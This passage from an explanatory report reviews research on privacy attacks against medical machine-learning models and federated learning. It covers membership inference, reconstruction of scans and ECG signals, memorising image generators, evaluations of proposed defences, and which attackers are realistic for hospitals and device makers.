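Even an AUC of 0.95 does not prove membership. If confidence varies equally in both groups of networks, a cut-off with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging the patient has a 50% chance of correctly flagging them. If the patient is flagged, an attacker who started with a 1% estimate that the patient is in the data should raise it to about 34%. An attacker who knows that the patient attended the hospital, and starts at 50%, can raise it to 98%. Francis and Wagner's objection about rare members therefore still applies, but it is weaker when the attacker already knows the patient.

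The attacker also needs one of the patient's records. Georg Kaissis, a senior author of the study, suggests it could come from a cyberattack (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026). Knowing that the patient was in the training data may reveal more than the record does, depending on the theme of the dataset. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone in its training data has cancer, which a stolen blood test might not show.

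Some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only part of their data. For some emergency patients, this was just their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, and for some patients in the ECG data, it was part of an ECG.

### Larger models and smaller groups

Larger models exposed more patients, and so did larger images. On the skin images, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network. The share of patients who did was 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type and 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a newer and much larger design, on images of 64 × 64 pixels. With the same transformer on images of 128 × 128 pixels, it was 1 in 10. That last model also diagnosed much better, so a hospital would have a reason to choose it.

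On CheXpert the risk also rose with size, though it was generally lower. The transformers were worse at diagnosis there than the convolutional networks, so a hospital that chose one would get both more risk and a worse model. Knolle and colleagues trained all the networks in this comparison with settings they had tuned for a small one, so better tuning might have changed the risk for the larger models.

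The risk also differs between groups of patients. Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest scores and compared their make-up with that of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Change in the group's share among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency records | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | +126% |
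| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| Mammograms | Findings that suggest cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |

Mammograms with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. The networks were trained only to rate breast density, using labels that contained nothing about tumours.

Most of the large increases occurred in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. One explanation, from theoretical work on rare cases, is that a model must fit unusual training examples closely to do well on similar patients later. But group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk, so it does not explain everything. Differences in risk between racial groups in the mammograms probably also reflect differences in breast density. The percentages are also relative, and a group can be over-represented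 in the top 1% while most of its members face almost no risk.

Training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model, reduced the risk. A smaller privacy budget reduced it further. With a budget of 1, the strongest protection tested, the risk for some patients still exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies. The guarantee covered single records, and some patients had contributed several.

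### An attack on published X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker on two models from TorchXRayVision, a free library of chest X-ray models. The attacker had no access to the training data and used a third model from the library as the only reference. The calculation ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

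These figures probably reflect differences between hospitals as well as membership. The members' X-rays came from one hospital and the outsiders' from another, and a model may be more confident on any X-ray from the hospital that supplied its training data, even one it never trained on. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a real attacker would also face it. A test with outsiders from the same hospital would show how much of the AUC is due to membership.

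Daniel Rückert, the study's other senior author, says in the TUM announcement that the overall risk is "not a tolerable risk". His judgement is about health data in general, but the measurements support it best for large models trained on patients with one sensitive condition.

### Rebuilding a scan from the model's answer

A diagnostic model turns a scan into a short list of probabilities. Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz (2025), in *Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion*, tried to turn the probabilities back into a scan. In their attack, MEDUSA, the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

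1. The attacker trains a substitute model of the same design on similar scans, for example from a public collection.
2. For each answer from the hospital's model, the attacker finds their own scans with the most similar answers and averages them.
3. The attacker adjusts this average over 500 steps to bring the substitute's answer closer to the hospital model's answer, while keeping the picture smooth.
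4. Another network turns the answer and the rough picture into a final image. The attacker has trained it on their own scans, for which the correct result is known.

Azhar and colleagues tested this on six public collections of 224 × 224 images. The table shows the average SSIM.

| Images | After step 3 | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.573 | 0.697 |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections of the retina) | 0.529 | 0.652 |
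| Abdominal CT | 0.550 | 0.673 |
| Tissue slides | 0.435 | 0.562 |
| Skin | 0.426 | 0.552 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.517 | 0.639 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.629 |

Each reconstruction is an attempt to copy one real person's scan. The researchers submitted test images from people who were not in the training data to the finished model, then rebuilt the images from its outputs. The experiment therefore shows a possible risk to patients whose results an attacker intercepts, but gives no direct evidence about patients whose scans were used to train the model.

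The models' outputs contain very little information about the individual. The retinal OCT model returns only four probabilities, which cannot describe the layers of one patient's retina, so most of the detail in a reconstruction must come from other people's scans. One of the study's defences also suggests this. It blends each output with similar ones, which at first makes the reconstructions worse. With more blending, their scores rise again as the images approach class averages, so part of the score can come from a generic image.

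The reconstructions also lost much of their medical content. When Azhar and colleagues trained networks only on reconstructed images, the networks' average diagnostic AUC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.891 for networks trained on the full real datasets. By contrast, the X-rays that MedLeak recovered from model updates kept most of their diagnostic value. Azhar and colleagues did not test whether anyone could match a reconstruction to the right patient. MEDUSA most likely produces a plausible scan of someone with similar findings.

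The attacker's scans came from the same collections as the targets. Azhar and colleagues expect worse results when the attacker's scans come from other hospitals or devices.

*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* tested the harder task of recovering training scans. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The attacker uses an adapted model's parameters to recover the list of features that the model computed for each training image, then tries to turn each list back into an image. The attack has worked on everyday photographs.

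The tests covered sixteen models and seven datasets of X-rays, tissue slides and eye images. The attack recovered features more successfully for X-rays than for the other two types, but the second step never produced a recognisable image. The paper rates the current risk as low. It also reports that the attack fails completely if developers leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a new final layer.

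### Image generators that copy scans

Hospitals and researchers sometimes train image generators on private scans so that they can share artificial images instead. This protects patients only if the artificial images are new. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) tested diffusion models by having each one generate as many images as it had trained on.

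To find copies, they trained another network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same scan, such as rotated ones. They then compared every generated image with every training image. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was more similar to a training image than 95% of training images were to their closest match among real scans outside the training set.

| Images | Training set | Training images copied at least once | Generated images that were copies |
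|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The ranges come from two software packages. On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. Because of how the researchers chose the threshold, a generator that copied nothing would still show a rate of around 5%.

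Some copies were more accurate than others. The small CT sections around plaques in the arteries kept most of their detail, and the X-rays closely resembled the originals. The knee scans kept the overall structure but lost small features, and one package's brain scans had severe errors. When a person checked 100 pairs for each of six combinations of model and dataset, the automatic method found 81–100% of the copies and correctly identified 86–95% of the other pairs as not being copies.

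In *RELICT-NI* (Aydin, Koch and colleagues, 2025), two senior experts compared each generated scan with its closest training scan. They classed 45 of 50 generated head CTs as replicas, but only 5 of 50 generated images of the brain's arteries. The CT generator was a diffusion model trained on 774 scans from 387 patients. The artery generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of model, trained on 1,782 scans. The test therefore cannot separate the effects of model type and amount of training data.

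Whether a model copies its training images probably depends on both its type and how it is trained. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (Akbar, Wang and Eklund, 2023) compared diffusion models and GANs on brain MRI and chest X-rays. The diffusion model's images were closer to the training images than the GAN's were, and smaller training sets made copying more likely. Dar and colleagues found that larger datasets, smaller models and random alterations of the training images reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. In their X-ray test, a GAN produced no real copies, but radiologists rated the diffusion model's images higher.

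*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) adds duplicate images and rare classes to the causes of copying. Models are more likely to copy images from classes with few examples, so patients with unusual conditions may again be at greater risk. The paper also provides a faster tool for finding copies, which a hospital could use before releasing artificial scans.

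An attacker without the training images cannot run such a check, so they would not know which generated scans are copies. But when nine in ten are, a scan picked at random is probably a copy. Although the copies have no names attached, a sharp one could be matched to a named scan with the methods that Packhäuser and colleagues used on X-rays. Copying may also affect whether the law treats the generator itself as personal data.

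An attacker who has both the generator and a patient's scan can test whether the generator was trained on that scan. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for medical images. It adds noise to the scan, has the model remove it and compares the result with the original, because models usually restore their training images more accurately than other images. Plain backgrounds are easy to restore in any scan and very fine detail is hard, so the test ignores both and compares only the intermediate level of detail.

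| Images | AUC, best earlier test | AUC, new test | Members found when 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.825 | 0.926 | 33% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.907 | 0.971 | 41% |

The brain MRI result has the same weakness as the attack on the published X-ray models, because all the outsiders came from a hospital that contributed no training data. The chest X-rays were drawn at random from one collection, so that result is more reliable. But the generator trained on only about 3,600 X-rays and went through them more than 5,000 times, which makes copying more likely. A generator trained on more scans for less time would probably give a lower score.

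Deciding what counts as a copy is harder for health records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that distinguish medical knowledge from leakage. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because a patient like that in the training data had the disease, it has revealed something about that patient. The warfarin dispute concerned the same distinction, which these tests let developers check.

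### Heat maps and stored features

Diagnostic software can show clinicians a heat map of the areas that most influenced its result. Unlike a list of probabilities, this map shows an attacker where the important features are. Earlier attacks on other kinds of images produced better reconstructions by combining heat maps with the model's answers.

*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's output, such as heat maps. Only four tried to recover private data, while most tried to copy the model. An attacker can obtain a heat map from a shared or stolen report, which limiting queries to the model does not prevent. An attacker can also compute an approximate heat map with a substitute model, so turning off the model's own heat maps may not be enough. The review concludes that no type of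 explanation is always unsafe. It recommends measuring the attack with and without the explanation, since many studies changed other things at the same time.

Stored image features can also reveal a patient's identity. *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* reports that features alone were enough to re-identify 40.3% of retinal photographs, 46.3% of retinal OCT images and 25.9% of chest X-rays.

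The same applies to the numerical summaries of DNA that Kreuer and colleagues reversed with a network they had trained on the public human reference genome. The reconstructions that identified people despite low similarity scores came from the hardest to reverse of their three DNA models. For the other two, the network recovered stretches of 10 to 15 letters almost exactly, and its reconstructions of 100-letter stretches had a similarity to the originals of about 0.67 out of 1.

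With these two models, an attacker also needed far fewer stretches of the genome to identify a person. An attacker who knew each stretch's position reached 99% accuracy with 32 stretches instead of 256, and one who had to work out the positions needed 64 or 128. The right person was always among the candidates. Kreuer and colleagues say that such summaries are common in research, but they do not name a service that releases them for patients.

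Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) found in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* that a network a researcher exports from a secure medical data archive can carry patients' images out with it.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

An attack may fail because the model retains too little information about its training data, or because the attacker used the wrong settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, show how easily a tester can confuse the two. They attacked face-recognition models, some with defences against model inversion. They kept the models and the image generator the same, but changed the error measure that guides the search and made the search steps ten times larger.

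On one set of faces, these changes increased the share of reconstructions that showed the right person by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The share rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence that weakens the gradients the standard attack follows, which makes the search harder but leaves the information in the model. It also rose for a model without any defence, from 82.3% to 96.9%.

Results also depended on the scoring method. Smith and colleagues used two face-recognition programs to judge the same reconstructions from one model. One program recognised the right person in 43.0% of them, and the other did so in 90.1%.

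These percentages don't carry over to medicine, where a class seldom stands for one person, but the reasoning does. A failed attack shows only what that attack, with those settings and that scoring method, could not recover. The failure to rebuild scans from medical foundation models is therefore good evidence about current methods but weaker evidence about future ones, especially because the first step of the attack partly worked on X-rays. An attacker can keep a copy of a published model, as with a stored model update, and try again later.

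## Are wearables and connected medical devices exposed in the same way?

Wearables and hospitals face different risks because a wearable's model update usually comes from one person. In experiments on motion sensors and ECGs, attackers could often link a recording to one wearer's update, or to the group of people whose data trained a model. There is less evidence that an attacker can rebuild the recording itself, and proposals for protecting IoMT devices rarely include a convincing test.

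### Why a device can't hide its wearer

An ECG patch worn for 24 hours produces about 17,000 ten-second windows if a new window starts every five seconds. All of them come from one patient, whereas a hospital that trains on 17,000 X-rays blends data from thousands of patients. That blending gave most of the protection in the X-ray simulation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues.

The inputs are also small. A ten-second window from one ECG lead, sampled 250 times per second, has 2,500 values, about a twentieth of the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 X-ray. Small inputs make an attacker's search easier, but the small models that run on wearables give the attacker fewer gradient entries.

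A simple model illustrates the effect of averaging on the device. Suppose its inputs are the wearer's age and heart rate, and its first layer is fully connected, so dividing a weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input. The device trains the model on three records from the same person.

| | Age | Heart rate | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 71 | 62 | −0.5 |
| Record 2 | 71 | 70 | −0.2 |
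| Record 3 | 71 | 90 | −0.1 |
| Summed gradients | −56.8 | −54.0 | −0.8 |
| Sum divided by its bias entry | 71 | 67.5 | |

The recovered heart rate is a blend of three readings, but the age is exact because it is the same in every record. More training doesn't hide the age, because each step of plain gradient descent adds some number to the bias total and 71 times that number to the age total, so their ratio stays at 71.

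If a second device has a 34-year-old wearer and the same bias total of −0.8, the division returns 52.5, the average of the two wearers' ages. With 1,000 devices contributing equally, replacing the 71-year-old with the 34-year-old would change the result by only 0.037 years. Averaging protects the wearer only if many devices take part in each round and secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing their separate updates.

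Models for sensor signals usually begin with convolutional layers, where this division doesn't work. But the same reasoning applies to whatever stays constant in one person's recordings, such as the shape of their heartbeat or the way they walk.

### Recognising a wearer's movements

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, tested this on five public datasets from phones and body-worn sensors. The models learned to recognise activities such as walking, lying down and climbing stairs. Each person in a dataset counted as one device.

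The attacker is the server, which keeps the model that the target's device uploads. The server already has some recordings from the target and from one or two other participants. It runs them through the target's model, which tends to be more confident about its own wearer's movements, and trains a second classifier to detect this difference in confidence. It then tries to pick out the target's recordings from a mixture in which they make up half, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

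The table shows the attack's accuracy after repeated rounds, for a small network with two convolutional layers.

| Dataset | People | Target mixed with one other person | Target mixed with two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR | 30 | 88% | 71% |
| WISDM | 36 | 85% | 92% |
| HAR70+ (aged 70 to 95) | 18 | 80% | 75% |
| HARTH | 22 | 85% | 83% |
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 77% | 81% |

Across all the networks and settings, the attack's accuracy ranged from 66% to 92%. Two standard techniques against overfitting gave little protection, and on HARTH the attack's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%.

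This attack is closer to re-identification than to membership inference, the name Chen and colleagues give it. It recognises how a person moves, so an attacker who already has recordings of the target can learn which other recordings belong to the same person. It doesn't determine whether a recording was in the training data. Chen and colleagues drew the target's recordings from both training and test data, and the finished models were almost as accurate on new data as on training data.

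The 92% result on HARTH came with a recall of 94%, so the attack wrongly flagged about 9% of other people's recordings. At that rate, if it searched one recording from each of 1,000 strangers, it would flag about 90 of them. Each result also depends on which people the researchers drew, which may explain why adding a third person made the attack worse on UCI HAR and better on WISDM.

### Recognising the people behind an ECG model

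In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) attacked finished models instead of updates. The models were encoders, which are networks that turn a recording into a list of features for other software to use. A company could train an encoder on unlabelled ECGs and offer it as an online service.

The researchers trained four encoders on each of five public ECG datasets and tested attackers with different levels of access. One saw only a score for each window, such as how well the encoder could fill in a hidden stretch of the signal. Another saw the encoder's features and measured how close they were to those of people it already knew were in the training data. Both combined up to 2,000 windows per person and were set to wrongly flag 1% of people who were not in the training data.

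The table gives the results for SimCLR, an encoder trained to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same window.

| Dataset | Recordings | Score only: AUC / members found | Features: AUC / members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | Wearable, 24 hours or more | 0.912 / 80% | 1.000 / 100% |
| CHFDB | Heart failure patients, 20–24 hours | 0.580 / 25% | 1.000 / 100% |
| LTDB | Long recordings, 21–24 hours | 0.594 / 25% | 0.750 / 67% |
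| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 30 minutes | 0.639 / 22% | 0.680 / 35% |
| SHAREE | People with high blood pressure, 24 hours | 0.637 / 14% | 0.690 / 26% |

Hiding the features doesn't always reduce leakage. For an encoder trained to fill in masked stretches of its input, the score leaked more than the features did on BUTQDB (AUC 0.944 versus 0.750).

The perfect results probably overstate the risk to individuals. All the members came from one dataset and all the outsiders from others, so the attack may partly recognise the equipment. The original recordings had between 128 and 1,000 readings per second, and the researchers converted them all to 250. A recording with 128 readings per second contains no frequencies above 64 cycles per second, and conversion can't restore them, so a network could use their absence to recognise the source.

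Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that linking a recording to a contributing hospital is itself a privacy risk. The sampling rate can't be the whole explanation either, because SHAREE has the lowest rate and one of the weaker results.

The tests also seem to have involved very few people. Many of the detection rates for the smaller datasets are fractions such as one third, two thirds or five sixths, which suggests groups of three to six members. A false-alarm rate of 1% cannot be measured with groups of that size, since one false alarm among a dozen outsiders is a rate of 8%.

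Knolle and colleagues found that only a small group of patients was highly exposed in their ECG results. These results are more reliable on this point because the patients inside and outside the training set came from the same collection. Wang and colleagues found weaker leakage in larger and more varied datasets, so a model trained on a small study group is the greater concern.

### Rebuilding a recording

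Neither of these studies tried to reconstruct a signal. *TS-Inverse* (2025) presents a gradient inversion attack on forecasting models, which predict the next readings in a series from earlier ones. A glucose monitor could use such a model to warn of low blood sugar.

Attacks designed for images and text worked less well on these models. One difficulty is that the correct answer in forecasting is itself a series of readings, so the attacker has to recover both the earlier readings and the later ones. TS-Inverse works in two stages:

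1. The attacker trains a network on similar data to estimate, from a gradient, the range in which each reading probably lies.
2. The attacker searches for a series that would have produced the observed gradient, with penalties for leaving those ranges or lacking a regular cycle and trend.

On four datasets, the reconstruction error was two to ten times lower than with five earlier methods. If the earlier errors were very large, even a tenth of that error could be too large to reveal anything about a person. Networks built from gated recurrent units, which process a series one step at a time, showed promise as a defence.

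Cycles and trends are natural priors for medical signals, since heartbeats repeat and glucose follows meals and sleep. But a heartbeat reconstructed with these priors may resemble a patient's only because most heartbeats look roughly alike, which is the same problem as with the average chest X-ray.

The most direct figure for medical sensors comes from *SAFE-MED for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in IoMT via Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2025), a paper that proposes a defence. It reports an "inversion accuracy" of 58% against ordinary federated learning, in experiments on ECGs, respiratory signals and heart-disease records. But the experiments spread ECGs from 48 patients over 100 simulated devices, so they did not test the feature that most distinguishes wearables from hospitals, which is that each device has its own wearer. They also did not cover EEG, glucose or motion data.

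The sceptical results don't settle the matter either, because Valadi and colleagues studied only images and leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data. The Swedish healthcare pilot that prompted their study used tables of patient data.

### What a recovered recording would reveal

An ECG can identify the person it was recorded from. The timing and shape of a heartbeat depend partly on the position of the heart and the path of its electrical signal, and they are fairly stable in one person. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recognised people from their ECGs and linked recordings across datasets after names had been removed. As with X-rays, the attacker needs a named recording to compare against, perhaps from a hospital or another device.

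Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *HealthGuard* that even a healthy heart signal can identify someone, because small variations in the intervals between normal beats can work as a biometric signature. They add that the timing of readings can leak information, since some devices measure more often when the wearer starts to exercise or something unusual happens.

A recording can also reveal the diagnosis. Atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia, shows up as irregular gaps between beats, so an attacker who recovers the signal can identify the condition without the label. A day of motion data shows when someone slept, went out or stayed in bed, and glucose readings can indicate diabetes and mealtimes.

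How much of this an attacker learns depends on the length of the recovered signal. A ten-second window could show atrial fibrillation if it was present then, but it could miss an arrhythmia that comes and goes. An attacker would need many windows in the right order to learn someone's daily routine. A model update doesn't normally contain the times of the readings, so the attacker might not know when each window was recorded.

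### Models that watch the network

Much of the work on federated learning for the IoMT involves training intrusion detectors rather than health models. These detectors learn from records of network traffic, such as the size, timing and destination of messages, to spot attacks on connected devices. Several hospitals might train one together because each sees only some of the attacks.

Inverting an update from such a detector would give the attacker traffic records, not heart rates or glucose levels. Traffic records can still be sensitive, because regular messages from an insulin pump suggest that someone in the household has diabetes, and their timing may show when that person is at home. But showing that an attack or defense works on an intrusion detector doesn't show that it would work on a model trained on patient readings such as ECGs.

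### Testing the protection schemes

Wearables have little capacity for strong protection. Alhawas and Rassam (2026) note in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* that limited energy and computing power rule out heavy cryptography and repeated secure rounds, and that many defences are designed for the resources of a cloud server. Devices also lose their connections, which complicates secure aggregation.

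Researchers have proposed many lighter schemes. *Federated Artificial Intelligence approaches for wearables and health devices* (Ranjbaran, Consoli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 technical papers from a November 2024 search. Privacy was the most common theme, but the papers largely omitted analysis of threats such as gradient inversion. Some systems were already in use, while many were still prototypes. Several relied on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. It can show who sent an update and whether anyone changed it, but it doesn't hide the update's contents.

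Two newer schemes did include attacks on themselves.

| | SAFE-MED | HealthGuard |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Model updates on their way to the server | Readings that devices send out |
| Method | Small neural networks scramble each update, and the device adds noise | The device adds noise to selected readings, and the server fills in the rest |
| Privacy attacks tested | Model inversion and gradient matching | Membership inference, inference of health conditions, and reconstruction |
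| Sensor data | ECGs from 48 patients and respiratory signals | Activity data from 9 people and stress data from 15 |
| Hardware | Simulated devices on a workstation, plus an emulated microcontroller | Simulated devices on a desktop PC |

SAFE-MED's developers report that their scheme reduced inversion accuracy from 58% to below 12%. However, the cloud server decrypts each device's update before combining them, so an honest-but-curious server has the same access to the updates as it would without the scheme. The encryption protects updates from interception in transit, which ordinary encrypted connections already do.

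The added noise provides little formal protection. The paper's formulas give a privacy budget of about 7 per round, assuming the common choice of a one-in-100,000 chance that the guarantee fails. A device takes part in about 15 of the 150 rounds, so its total budget is more than 100, compared with 1 in the strictest test by Knolle and colleagues.

The reported 85% reduction in leakage is also hard to interpret. The paper defines leakage as the attacker's relative error in recovering the update and treats a low value as safe, but a low error would mean that the attacker had succeeded.

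The hardware test is more useful but still limited. On an emulated ARM Cortex-M4, a chip common in wearables, the scheme took 1.02 milliseconds per round and used 47 of the 64 kilobytes of working memory. At 80 MHz, 1.02 milliseconds is about 82,000 clock cycles. The first layer of the scrambling network needs 128 multiplications for each number in the update, so at one multiplication per cycle the chip could process only about 640 numbers in that time. The measured time therefore probably doesn't cover a whole model update, and it can't include training the model.

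HealthGuard protects readings rather than model updates. The reported success rate of membership inference against it is only 8.7%. If that figure is accuracy in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, it is worse than guessing, and an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 91.3% of the time. If it is the share of members found, it is hard to interpret without the share of non-members wrongly flagged.

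HealthGuard's reported running time of 2 milliseconds and energy use of 38 millijoules per 1,000 samples also come from simulated devices. The test computer had a desktop processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, about a million times as much memory as the Cortex-M4. The developers add that they tested only recordings of limited length, whereas a patient may wear a monitor continuously for years.

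## Which attackers are realistic for hospitals and device makers?

An attacker who can access a hospital's archive has little reason to invert a model, because the archive holds the original scans with patients' names attached. Model inversion is more useful to people who can access a model or its updates but not the records used to train it, including partner organisations, staff at the coordinating body and anyone who obtains a released model.

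| Attacker | What they can see | What else they need | What they could gain | What would stop or expose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious partner hospital | The global model after every round | A federation with very few sites, or a patient's record to test | With two sites, the other site's update; with more, mainly membership inference | More sites and added noise; little would expose work on its own computers |
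| Insider at the coordinating body | Each site's update and the training settings, unless the sites hide their updates | An update from very few images, or the power to alter the model | Usually nothing recognisable; nearly perfect scans if sites accept an altered model | Secure aggregation combined with model checks at each site |
| Intruder on the server | The same as the insider, plus any stored updates | A stolen login or a software flaw | The same as the insider, and possibly control of the sites' computers | Multifactor authentication, prompt security fixes, limits on what the server can run at a site |
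| Dishonest software supplier | Whatever its code can read at the hospital, including original scans | A hospital that runs the code without close review, and a way to send data out | Original scans and records, with no need for inversion | Code review and control over outgoing data |
| User who can only query a released model | The model's answers | The patient's record | A clue that the patient was in the training data, or a typical image of a class | Accounts, query limits and logs |
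| Someone who downloads the model | All its parameters, indefinitely | The patient's record, or nothing if the model is an image generator | Stronger membership tests; copies of training scans from some generators | Testing before release; almost nothing afterwards |

### Few federations train on real patients

The first three attackers need a working federation, and few exist. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 107 healthcare studies, ten of which reported real deployment. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) cites another review, in which 5.2% of 612 studies, or about 32, involved real clinical use. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) found that six of 68 studies were truly distributed. The share is higher under a looser definition.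 In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine of the 22 studies used real data from several sites.

*Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 to distinguish simulated from real federation. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into simulated hospitals. At level 2, they gather data from several hospitals in one place and then split it. Real federation begins at level 3, where each institution keeps its own data. Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated their nine hospitals, so their study is below level 3.

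Even large networks have often trained on only part of their membership. The table draws mostly on the comparison by Garcia-Dias and colleagues.

| Network | Size | What has run on it |
|---|---|---|
| FeTS | 71 sites on six continents | Training on 6,314 real MRI cases |
| RACOON | All 38 German university hospitals | Training at six of them, on 582 lung CT scans |
| CODA, Québec | Eight hospitals, 1.09 million patients | Statistical analysis at three; training only in simulation |
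| BloodCounts! | Five institutions in four countries | Live training between two; the 25-centre result is a simulation |
| FLIP | One site in the UK, one in Thailand | Training on artificial chest X-rays |
| Nordic-Baltic network | Nine institutions in five countries | Early tests on public text |
| Cancer AI Alliance | Four US cancer centres | Eight projects on de-identified clinical data |

The Nordic-Baltic row comes from *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024), and the last row comes from an announcement by Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle. An attacker who perfectly inverted the FLIP updates would have recovered images of people who do not exist, and one who attacked the early Nordic-Baltic tests would have recovered text that anyone could download.

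Work on wearables is also at an early stage. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* covers 17 studies on predicting mental health risks, and only a few of them ran pilots on actual phones or embedded devices.

### Who runs the server?

One of the partners often hosts the server, so the curious partner and the coordinating insider can work for the same organisation. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) draws on a prototype network of the US National Cancer Institute, in which a "prime site" sets up the network for the others and is also responsible for the model. Fred Hutch, one of the four founding centres of the Cancer AI Alliance, is also its coordinating centre, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). According to Dana-Farber, each centre connects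 to a central component that organises the work.

Other networks separate the roles more clearly. FLIP, developed by a team at King's College London, has its hub on Amazon's cloud, and each hospital runs its own node. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, led by a cancer research institute, has a similar design. Its hub receives only table names, record counts and date ranges, and a researcher needs each hospital's approval before analysing its data. The platform's operators acknowledge in *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (October 2026) that this design cannot guarantee privacy by itself.

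The members of the Nordic-Baltic network include universities, hospital organisations, a supplier of health record software and a health technology company. As joint controllers, they decide together why and how to process the data and share legal responsibility for it. Each member obtains the permits its own country requires. A code of conduct commits them to encryption, access control and confidentiality, and a consortium agreement sets out how to settle disputes. The network also uses multifactor authentication and differential privacy.

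Peltonen and Chomutare, who helped run the network, say the partners spent months on the code of conduct and their common model. They still call joint controllership a fragile arrangement that will hold "only until tested", because Europe has no legal framework for health data networks across several countries. Such agreements probably deter a university hospital, which could lose its reputation and licence. They are much less useful for detecting misuse, because a partner can copy a model file and analyse it on its own computers.

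Research papers pay less attention to governance than these networks do. Of 38 studies in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, 16 discussed governance mechanisms. Shi, Li and Cai found that 36 of their 68 cancer-imaging studies protected privacy only by keeping data local.

### Controls on who may take part

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, worry about partners who hold valid logins but exceed their permission. For example, a hospital's ethics approval may expire mid-study while its computer keeps training the model. In an earlier review, they found that 87 of 89 healthcare federated learning methods did not verify the identity of the computers taking part.

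The FLA³ platform checks before every round that the study is still valid, that the hospital belongs to it and that the hospital's role allows the requested action. If any information is missing, the platform denies the request. It writes each decision to a signed log so that later changes are detectable. All 47 test requests, including 19 attempts to get around the rules, produced the expected decision.

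Those tests covered the component that makes the decisions. Garcia-Dias and colleagues, who have a competing platform called FLIP, read FLA³'s public code in September 2026 and found that it enforced the check on only one type of call, so the messages that followed went through without it. FLIP had a gap too, because people with hub-level roles recorded the approvals in the UK–Thailand run. Since a FLIP release on 29 September 2026, approving a project for a hospital has required permission at that hospital, although the hub appointed the first people to hold that permission.

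These controls determine who may join and what they may run. An authorised insider could still copy an update and try to invert it elsewhere, and the log would show only a normal training round.

### What insiders and partners could learn

An insider who only reads updates may learn very little from them. In the FLIP run, each site had about 1,900 training images and went through them five times per round in batches of four, or about 2,375 training steps per update. The sites trained only a new final layer on top of a large, unchanged pretrained network, so each update took up tens of kilobytes. At four bytes per number, a 40-kilobyte update holds 10,000 numbers, a fifth of the number of pixels in one 224 × 224 X-ray, and 1,900 images contributed to them. Inverting such an update would at best give blended image features. A project that trains the whole network at a site with a handful of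 scans would give the insider much more information.

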